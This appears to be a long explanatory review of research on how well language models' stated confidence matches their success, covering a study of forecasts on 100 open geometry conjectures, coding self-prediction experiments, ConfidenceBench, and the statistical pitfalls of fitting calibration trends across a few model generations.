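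AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified measure what a model can recall without tools. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so a model with search could look up most of the answers. It could also find a published copy of the questions and answers. Results with and without search therefore belong in separate tables.

Jackson and colleagues argue that recall still matters when search is available. A model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing, and a model that can't judge what it can reliably recall will search when it doesn't need to or fail to search when it should. Confidence can therefore also help decide when to look something up. For that purpose, a model that recalls few facts but recognises its gaps may be more useful than one that recalls more and guesses at the rest.

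A model can be overconfident even when it has evidence to work from. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on agentic question answering, in which they use evidence instead of relying on memory. In the simpler of two conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its mean confidence in them was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Its overconfidence was within 2 points of 17, the maximum possible at that accuracy. When the evidence was buried, the model still gave nearly all of its answers with at least 90% confidence. Its mean confidence in those was 98.4%, and 81% were right.

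## Testing confidence on problems no one has solved

Open research problems have no recorded answer, so the model forecasts its chance of solving a problem and then tries to solve it, and an expert or a proof checker decides whether it succeeded. In mathematics the checker is often Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. This method avoids wrong answer keys and leaked answers. However, the forecast is about finishing a piece of work, so it depends on the time, money and tools the model will have.

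### Forecasts for 100 conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran this test in geometric analysis, which applies calculus to curved shapes. On 12 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. Half were little known and half moderately well known. The model assigned each one a probability of success between 50% and 99%. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 until 1 September, using web search and software for calculations, while other copies reviewed their work.

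An audit then removed 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and five had faulty statements. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87.

| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 (10.3%) |

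The forecasts add up to about 54 successes. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, far below the mean forecast. Because the forecasts were too high in every row, the ECE equals the mean forecast minus the success rate, which is 51 points.

The model's confidence figures had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than either of two constant forecasts would have scored. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, because the squared error is always 0.5². Forecasting the true success rate every time would have scored 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.09.

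With the five groups in the table, the Brier score splits into a squared calibration error of about 0.267, which reflects the level of the forecasts, and a refinement of about 0.083. Replacing each forecast with its group's success rate would lower the score to about 0.083, slightly better than the 0.093 for a constant forecast of 10.3%. Even that small gain is overstated, because the group success rates are calculated from the same nine successes used to score them.

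Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a promising simplification for a proof. Its only 90% forecast in the final set was for a problem about a minimal hypersurface, and the attempt ended in inequalities it could not prove. Another problem, with a forecast of 85%, reduced to showing whether two quantities were positive or negative, which the model also could not do.

### Choosing which problems to attempt

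The forecasts were still some help in picking problems. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one in about 71% of pairs. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. A random choice of 17 problems would include fewer than two solved ones on average, but it would include four or more about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

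Links between problems weaken the evidence further. One argument solved two related problems and another solved three, so the nine solutions amount to only about six separate successes. Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related problems from the 92 that were open at the time of the forecasts. The 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance value of 0.5. Among the better-known conjectures the AUROC was only 0.167, but this figure means little because the model solved just one of them.

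A model can also rank problems usefully without self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said it could solve a question and another said it couldn't, their answers barely helped predict which would do better, after adjustment for overall accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra may likewise have recognised which conjectures looked tractable in general. A second model's forecasts for the same 87 problems would help test this. If they predicted GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's successes equally well, its own forecasts would show no special knowledge of itself.

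### How the design affects the result

HLE's builders selected questions that models had failed, but here the model selected problems on which its own forecast was high. A calibrated model would still look calibrated, because its 60% forecasts would come true 60% of the time whether or not its 30% forecasts were on the list. But if a model's forecasts contain random errors, this selection makes it look overconfident, because forecasts that are too high by chance are more likely to be selected.

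Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems. It forecasts 10% for a random half of them and 50% for the rest, so its mean forecast is right. If researchers keep only the problems with a 50% forecast, the model still solves 30% of them and looks overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Errors of this kind are unlikely to explain the whole 51-point gap. For its forecasts to be right on average across all the conjectures it considered, the model would have had to reject about five for every one it listed, give each rejected one a 0% chance of being solved, and yet be able to solve a tenth of them. If it could solve fewer than a tenth, it would have had to reject even more.

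Of the 100 original forecasts, 23 were exactly 50%, the minimum allowed, which may mean that the model added doubtful problems to reach the number requested. Because no forecast was below 50%, the study also can't show whether the model recognises problems that are beyond it. The test would avoid both difficulties if mathematicians chose the problems and the model could give any forecast from 0% to 100%.

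#### Effort

Khaitan and colleagues do not specify how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked longer on problems with high forecasts, the extra time may have helped it solve more of them, which would raise the AUROC. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't prove that following the forecasts would save compute.

Two other projects show how much the budget affects results, although neither asked for forecasts. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, most of which had probably received little attention. The share solved rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, a model that solves 30% of problems for $50 each would solve about 40% for $500 each, so whether a forecast of 35% was too high or too low would depend on the budget.

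In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed the problems and the budget in advance. They gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. In less systematic further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved two more conjectures, each in only one of three tries. Success on an open problem can therefore depend on luck, and repeated attempts would give a better estimate of the chance of success, which a forecast is meant to match.

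#### The audit

The number of solved problems also depends on which ones count.

| Problems counted | Total | Solved | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 100 | 13 | 0.346 | 0.709 |
| Open at the time of the forecasts | 92 | 11 | 0.347 | 0.660 |
| Same list, intended problem solved | 92 | 9 | 0.350 | 0.718 |
| Same list without faulty statements | 87 | 9 | 0.351 | 0.714 |

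The overconfidence hardly depends on these choices, but the AUROC does. Two of the 13 solutions on the original list predate the forecasts, because the model had found them while compiling the list. Two others relied on mistakes in the wording of the problems. In one, the statement allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the central equation automatically true, so the model had disproved the statement as written but not the intended conjecture.

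Checking for earlier solutions is equally important. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a search through 700 problems labelled "open" in a database of Erdős's questions. The search settled 13, eight of them by finding an existing solution in the literature. Khaitan and colleagues say their own solutions still need uniform literature searches to rule out rediscovery.

Lean confirmed the formal proofs of all nine solutions, but its mathematical library lacks much of geometric analysis. Most of the proofs therefore assume some geometric facts and prove only the rest of the argument.

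### Forecasts on coding tasks

A study from December 2025 asked whether models could predict their own success at programming, where automatic tests decide the outcome. It ran three experiments:

- **Single problems.** Models saw Python tasks from a benchmark called BigCodeBench and estimated their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. All were overconfident, though most separated successes from failures better than chance.
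- **Contracts.** Models received nine offers in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. They gave a forecast, accepted or declined, and learned the result of each contract they accepted.
- **Long tasks.** Models worked on about 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, with up to 70 actions for each. They gave a new forecast after every action and another after submitting their work.

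In the contract experiment, the models could solve half the tasks, so accepting every offer would break even on average, while perfect judgement would earn $4.50 over nine offers. Some models, particularly Claude models, became much less overconfident after failures and made better decisions, while others changed little. The models' choices were approximately rational given their own forecasts, so their poor decisions came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

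The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models then in the study had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could do well on these only by predicting which tasks are hard for language models in general. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks that one model can solve and another can't, where a model's estimates of its own ability would matter most.

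More capable models were often no better at forecasting. On single problems, discrimination improved with general capability among the Claude models but not among the GPT or Llama models. In the contract experiment, Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models tested. On the long tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, substantially reduced its overconfidence. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

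The first two experiments excluded hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a short problem before forecasting whether it would. Moran and Whiting found signs of this in mathematics, where reasoning models tried to work out the answer when asked only whether they could. The same thing can happen with open problems, since GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved two conjectures while making its list.

### Before an attempt and after it

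A forecast made before a model attempts a problem can prevent a hopeless attempt. A rating made afterwards can draw on the finished work, so one would expect it to be more accurate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 100 difficult software tasks. Before each attempt, a copy of the model made a forecast after reading the code, which it could not run. Afterwards, another copy reviewed the proposed change, with either a neutral prompt or instructions to look for bugs.

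| | Success rate | Overconfidence before | After, neutral | After, bug search | AUROC before | After, neutral | After, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 | 39 | 26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 | 55 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 | 34 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, forecasts made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the neutral reviews did, but with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change may raise the reviewer's confidence. On one task, the forecast gave a 45% chance of success because the solution required the exact name of a browser setting. The review of the proposed code put the chance at 82%, but the code failed.

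The bug search reduced overconfidence for every model, but GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally on good and bad changes. The other two models' confidence fell more on bad changes, although these differences weren't significant either.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found instead that on ordinary questions with known answers, confidence stated after answering was generally better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, than confidence stated beforehand. The gains were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem may reveal difficulties that the question doesn't show. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could inspect a change but not test it, which may be why seeing the work helped them less.

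On long tasks, confidence may become informative only at the very end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models search the web for answers to difficult questions, including 157 from HLE, and state their confidence at every step. The mean AUROC was 0.85 at the end but no more than 0.60 halfway through. The models often switched to a different line of search, so their earlier confidence referred to one they had abandoned.

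Rating a finished proof can work well even when forecasting a solution does not. In *QED* (2026), a checking system based on GPT-5.5 examined 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects and accepted 17, all of which experts upheld. This is strong evidence that its acceptances were reliable, though 17 correct acceptances are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%. The result doesn't show how many sound proofs the system rejected.

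Finished engineering work seems harder for models to judge. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), each model read the record of its own completed run and forecast its score on hidden test cases. Every model's mean forecast was too high, by 13 to 40 points. Gemini 4 Argon had the largest error, even though on AA-Omniscience it seldom guessed at facts it didn't know.

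## Fitting a trend through a few model generations

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, has a calibration error of 89 points on HLE. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an error of 50 points. A line fitted through results from only a few models doesn't reliably show how fast the error is falling or when it will reach zero.

### A line through four OpenAI models

The example uses four of OpenAI's main releases. The errors for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5 come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and the error for o3 comes from Han and colleagues.

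| | Released | Months since May 2024 | Calibration error | Value on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0 | 89 | 91.4 | −2.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 7 | 83 | 68.1 | 14.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 | 34 | 54.9 | −20.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 15 | 50 | 41.6 | 8.4 |

The usual method, least squares, finds the line with the smallest total of squared differences.

1. Average the months and the errors, which gives 8.25 months and 64 points.
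2. For each model, multiply its distance from the average month by its distance from the average error, and add the results: (−8.25 × 25) + (−1.25 × 19) + (2.75 × −30) + (6.75 × −14) = −407.
3. Add up the squared distances from the average month: 8.25² + 1.25² + 2.75² + 6.75² = 122.75.
4. Divide the first total by the second. The slope is −3.3 points a month.

The line passes through the two averages, so its value in May 2024 is 64 + 3.32 × 8.25, or 91.4 points.

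The margin of error depends on how far the models lie from the line. The squared differences in the last column add up to 733. Fitting a line's slope and height to four points leaves two degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter. Dividing 733 by 2 and taking the square root gives a typical scatter of 19.1 points. Dividing that by √122.75 gives a standard error of 1.73 for the slope.

Two degrees of freedom give a poor estimate of the scatter, so the 95% margin is 4.30 standard errors instead of the 1.96 it would be with many models. That is 7.4 points a month either way, which puts the 95% interval for the slope at −10.7 to +4.1. The data are compatible with a very fast fall, no change or a rise. The line accounts for 65% of the variation in the four errors, but four points with no real trend would fit a line at least this well about one time in five.

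The line reaches zero calibration error in late summer 2026 if it is extended forwards. For a model released in November 2026, it gives −8, which is impossible. The lowest calibration error on Scale Labs' leaderboard late that month was 20. The 95% interval for a single new model released that month runs from −194 to +178, which covers every possible result.

### Which model represents a generation

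OpenAI released o4-mini, which had a calibration error of 57, alongside o3. The table shows how the trend line changes when o4-mini replaces o3 or when one model is left out.

| Models in the fit | Slope per month | 95% interval | Line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | −3.3 | −10.7 to +4.1 | Late summer 2026 |
| Without o3 | −2.6 | −14.6 to +9.3 | Spring 2027 |
| Without GPT-5 | −4.5 | −42.3 to +33.2 | Early 2026 |
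| o4-mini in place of o3 | −2.8 | −6.0 to +0.4 | Early 2027 |

The predicted date moves by more than a year depending on which models are in the fit. Replacing o3 with o4-mini makes the fall slower but look more certain, because o4-mini lies closer to the line. Someone looking for a trend could choose o4-mini and report a result that is almost statistically significant.

There are reasons for either choice. o3 was the larger and more accurate model, so it is the natural successor to o1. But its confidence was unusually low for an OpenAI model, and GPT-5's estimated confidence was much higher again. Reasoning effort is another choice. Han and colleagues tested both models at the "high" setting, and a lower one might have given different errors. The 95% interval assumes that the researcher chose the models and settings without looking at the results, so it doesn't account for a choice among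 several possible lines.

The first and last models also have the most influence on the slope. A 10-point change in GPT-4o's error would change the slope by 0.67 points a month, and the same change in GPT-5's error would change it by 0.55. The same change for o3, which is nearer the middle of the period, would change the slope by only 0.22.

### A straight line on a limited scale

A calibration error can't go below 0 or above 100 points, but a sloped straight line eventually does both. One remedy is to fit the line to the log-odds of the error, ln(e / (100 − e)), where e is the error in points. The log-odds have no limits, and converting the fitted line back to points gives an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100 and flattens near both ends.

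For the four OpenAI models, the log-odds of the error fall by 0.17 a month. The curve never reaches zero, which removes the impossible predictions, but it gives an error of about 5 points for November 2026, far below the lowest published result. The 95% interval for a new model that month runs from almost 0 to more than 99 points, because the fit uses only four models.

A sensible curve would also flatten out at the noise floor (up to about 5 points on HLE) rather than fall to zero.

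### Other changes between the models

Accuracy rose from 2.7% to 25.3% over the same 15 months. At the four models' accuracies, a model that always stated 100% confidence would have had calibration errors of 97, 92, 80 and 75 points, and a line fitted to those errors falls by 1.6 points a month. Rising accuracy can therefore explain almost half of the fitted slope. The remaining slope of −1.7 points a month reflects lower estimated confidence and has a 95% interval from −8.2 to +4.7.

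GPT-4o and o1 were also among the models used to screen HLE's questions, while o3 and GPT-5 were not. Some of the drop from the first two points on the line to the last two may therefore come from this screening.

All four results come from the 2,500 questions the organisers finalised in April 2025, so changes to the question set did not affect this line. Extending it with results from HLE-Rolling would mix two tests. Changing the prompt could also shift individual points, as it did for o3 on easy arithmetic.

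### Later results

Models released after GPT-5 give a fairer test of the line, because it wasn't fitted to their errors. Scale Labs listed GPT-5 Pro with an error of 49 in February 2026 and, by May, GPT-5.4 Pro with an error of 38. The line predicts 22 and 12 for those listing dates, which is too low by 27 and 26 points. A forecast that OpenAI's error would stay at GPT-5's 50 points would have missed by 1 and 12 points.

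Adding GPT-5.4 Pro to the original four models, with a date of March 2026 (roughly the middle of the period in which it first appeared), changes the slope to −2.5 points a month. The 95% interval narrows to between −5.8 and +0.7, and the line reaches zero in March 2027 instead of late summer 2026. Pro models use more compute than the standard versions, so even this comparison may overstate the improvement between generations.

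Other companies' results don't fit the line either. Scale Labs' November 2026 leaderboard has 24 entries that weren't among the 33 models listed on 7 August 2025. Of these, 22 have a published calibration error, with a mean of 53 points. Twenty have an error above 38 points, the line's value for September 2025, and the line falls after that. Some of the entries may be older models that Scale Labs tested late, but there is no sign in their results that errors were on course to reach zero in 2026.

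### Why fifty models are not fifty independent results

Using all 53 leaderboard entries with a calibration error would solve the shortage of data only if each entry added new information. Entering each of the four OpenAI models twice shows the problem. The slope stays at −3.3, but the regression now has eight data points and six degrees of freedom. The 95% interval shrinks to between −5.8 and −0.9, which excludes zero, even though the duplicates add no information.

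Many leaderboard entries are closely related, though not exact copies. A company's successive models often share training data and methods, and a decision about how to train one model's stated confidence can carry over to the next. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructed a family tree of language models by comparing the text they produced. In a tree with 111 open models and 14 from OpenAI, the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Pythia, Qwen and Bloom families formed distinct groups.

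Models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, so the leading models from different companies may be less independent than weaker ones. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the study found no public statement of a link between them. Grouping models by developer would miss such a link.

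In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the 15 models' answers together gave much less information than 15 independent answers would have. A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

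These studies measured answers, and two models can give the same wrong answer with different stated confidence, so the studies don't show how strongly calibration errors are correlated. Their results still make it unsafe to assume zero correlation, especially because every model on the leaderboard answers the same questions and is marked against the same key.

#### Allowing for families

Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) tests whether a language's choice between prefixes and suffixes is correlated with its choice between prepositions and postpositions. Its hierarchical model gives each language a component shared with its family and one of its own. This model fitted the data far better than one that treated every language as independent. The paper found a correlation between the two features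 across families, but could not determine whether they were also correlated within families.

For AI models, the developer could take the place of the language family. A simple version treats each developer as one observation. Between the oldest and newest main models compared earlier, calibration error fell by 51 points at OpenAI, 37 at Google and 37 at Anthropic. The average fall is 42 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 62. Because the interval excludes zero, three companies are enough to support a fall in error, if their results are independent and the choice of models is fair.

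The three companies' results support a trend in calibration error, but the same calculation does not support a general fall in stated confidence. Subtracting the rise in accuracy leaves an estimated fall in confidence of about 9 points at OpenAI and 5 at Anthropic, and a rise of 5 at Google. The average is a fall of 3 points, with an interval from a 15-point rise to a 21-point fall.

Another problem with pooling the whole leaderboard by date is that the mix of developers changes over time. If later entries came mostly from companies whose models had always stated lower confidence, the average error would fall even if no company's models had improved. The leaderboard also lists no release dates, so someone would have to add them and decide how to date previews and updated versions.

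### What ConfidenceBench adds

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models chose one of four options and stated a confidence. Each model answered every question three times.

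The main measure is the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would give 0.1875, and five models did worse. A human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated. Their example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst score, 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models. But Flash-Lite is a smaller model, so comparing it with Gemini 2.5 Pro mixes size with age. The next table compares models within the same product line, except for the last pair, where Flash-Lite and Flash are only near equivalents. The baseline is the score from stating the model's overall accuracy every time, a(1 − a).

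| | Accuracy | Brier score | Baseline | Improvement on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0% |
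| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −48% |

In the Opus, Sonnet and Gemini Pro lines, each new model improves on the Brier score of the one before it by more than the change in accuracy explains. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, for example, accuracy fell slightly while the Brier score improved by 0.038. This is better evidence that confidence estimates are improving than anything on the HLE leaderboard, but it covers only two companies.

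Part of the improvement may come from models recognising which group a question belongs to. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly in three of the four groups and 25% of the unknowable ones. If it states 90% confidence on every question in the first three groups and 25% on the rest, its Brier score is 41% better than the baseline, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within any group. Recognising unanswerable questions would help less on HLE, where nearly every question looks difficult and has a definite answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error of 7 points on ConfidenceBench, but a root-mean-square error of 46 on HLE.

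#### What 200 questions can detect

The smallest difference a test can detect depends on how much squared errors vary between questions. A standard deviation of 0.25 is plausible for models with Brier scores between 0.1 and 0.2. If two models answered separate sets of 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores would be 1.96 × 0.25 × √(2/200), or about 0.05.

Comparing the models question by question reduces the margin, because both tend to do badly on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.6 between their squared errors, the margin falls to about 0.03. A real difference would then need to be about 0.044 for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 1,900 questions.

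The 0.046 improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is therefore convincing if the correlation is that high, but many smaller differences are not. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at standard reasoning effort, 0.121 at high and 0.141 at low. Even the largest of these gaps, 0.024, is too small to establish with 200 questions. It is also about half the Opus improvement, so changing the effort setting between generations could hide or exaggerate a trend.

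The published standard deviations can make the scores look more precise than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score is 0.145 ± 0.001, for example, but the ±0.001 reflects only how much the score changed between three runs on the same questions. It doesn't account for the choice of questions, and asking 200 questions three times is not equivalent to asking 600 different ones.

### Where trends work well

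Trends in accuracy can be reliable when they draw on many models and tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that account for the most variation between models. The first average, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

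Within each model family, general ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used in training. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing into ability, so Ruan and colleagues could put models from different families on one scale and then fit an S-shaped curve to their results on a harder task.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting curves to 47 weaker models and predicting the results of 30 stronger ones. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, where the formulas predicted results on several tasks well. They found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models could be enough for reliable predictions, but they consider the three to five available in a typical family too few. The OpenAI example, with four models, is in that range.

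Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that share none, and it can drop an old benchmark that becomes too easy.

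The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The margin of error is about a fifth of the slope, whereas for the four OpenAI models it is more than twice the slope.

A forecast made from this trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration, and it gave a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulated histories where progress never sped up. If a change of pace is that hard to detect with data on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, a few calibration errors can't show that one has occurred.

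### Whether the method carries over to calibration

Pooling results across tests works for accuracy because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. It is much less clear that calibration on one test predicts calibration on others. o3 was overconfident by 35 points on HLE and underconfident by 13 points on easy arithmetic. A single calibration score would not show this difference, so a pooled method would need at least two numbers for each model, one for its general level of confidence and one for how well that confidence follows its chance of being right.

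Ability and stated confidence also change for different reasons. General ability tends to rise with computing power, which has grown fairly steadily. Stated confidence depends heavily on how a company trains a model to respond, and can change abruptly. No smooth curve would have predicted the sharp drop in estimated confidence with o3 and the partial rebound with GPT-5.

Larger models often have lower calibration errors, as Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022, but newer work shows that this may reflect higher accuracy rather than changes in stated confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose and expected calibration error fell with size in every family tested. Median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% for every model and task, so calibration improved because accuracy moved closer to that range.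 Google's models showed the same pattern on HLE. Such a trend can't continue once accuracy reaches the stated confidence, because further gains would make the models underconfident.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) pooled several measures of confidence quality across models, data sets and ways of obtaining confidence. It found that confidence quality improved mildly with model size, but often inconsistently across methods and models. In the December 2025 study of coding tasks, more capable models were likewise often no better at predicting their own success.

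A trend can be fitted to Brier scores, but it may be too uncertain to be useful. *ForecastBench* (2024) tested models on questions about future events and found that their Brier scores improved with the amount of computing used to train them. If that relationship held, models would match superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ training operations. The 95% interval runs from about 10²⁶ to 8.7 × 10²⁸, a nearly 900-fold range. Brier scores also improve when models know more, so even a precise trend would not isolate calibration.

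A pooled analysis of calibration would need many models tested on several of the same benchmarks with comparable prompts. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Published calibration results rarely overlap that much, and they mix root-mean-square errors, expected calibration errors and Brier scores. Researchers could calculate the same measures for all the models if the confidence and mark for every answer were released.

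### A sounder procedure

A better study of calibration over time would settle its choices before seeing the results:

1. Fix the questions, answer key, prompt and judge. The questions should be hard enough that the newest models still miss many, but nobody should select them because a model in the comparison failed them. A large private set with checked answers would be best.
2. Write down a rule for choosing models. It could take each company's most capable generally available model on its release date, at the highest effort setting open to ordinary customers. Running a standard setting as well would show how much the result depends on effort.
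3. Run every model on all the questions and save the full replies, in case the answer key changes.
4. Compare models question by question, drawing the same questions for both in each bootstrap repetition.
5. Separate calibration from accuracy. Alongside calibration error, the study should report accuracy, mean confidence, AUROC and the improvement in Brier score over a model that always states its accuracy. These figures should also appear for each type of question, so that recognising an unanswerable type doesn't pass for recognising individual mistakes.
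6. Estimate a slope for each developer and then average the slopes, with a margin based on the number of developers. The 95% multiplier is 4.30 for three developers, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. New developers therefore add more evidence than extra versions of the same model.
7. Record a forecast before the next release, with an interval and the rule for choosing the model. A second forecast of no change should accompany it, since a trend is useful for prediction only if it does better than that.

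A realistic forecast of calibration error for OpenAI's next main model on HLE would be very wide. From GPT-4o through o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, the error changed by −6, −49, +16, −1 and −11 points, a root mean square of 24. If we start from GPT-5.4 Pro's error of 38 and assume no overall trend, a 95% interval based on those five changes runs from 0 to 99. Almost any result would fall inside it, so one correct forecast would be little evidence that the method works. Recording forecasts for several developers over many releases would show whether a fitted trend predicts better than assuming no change.
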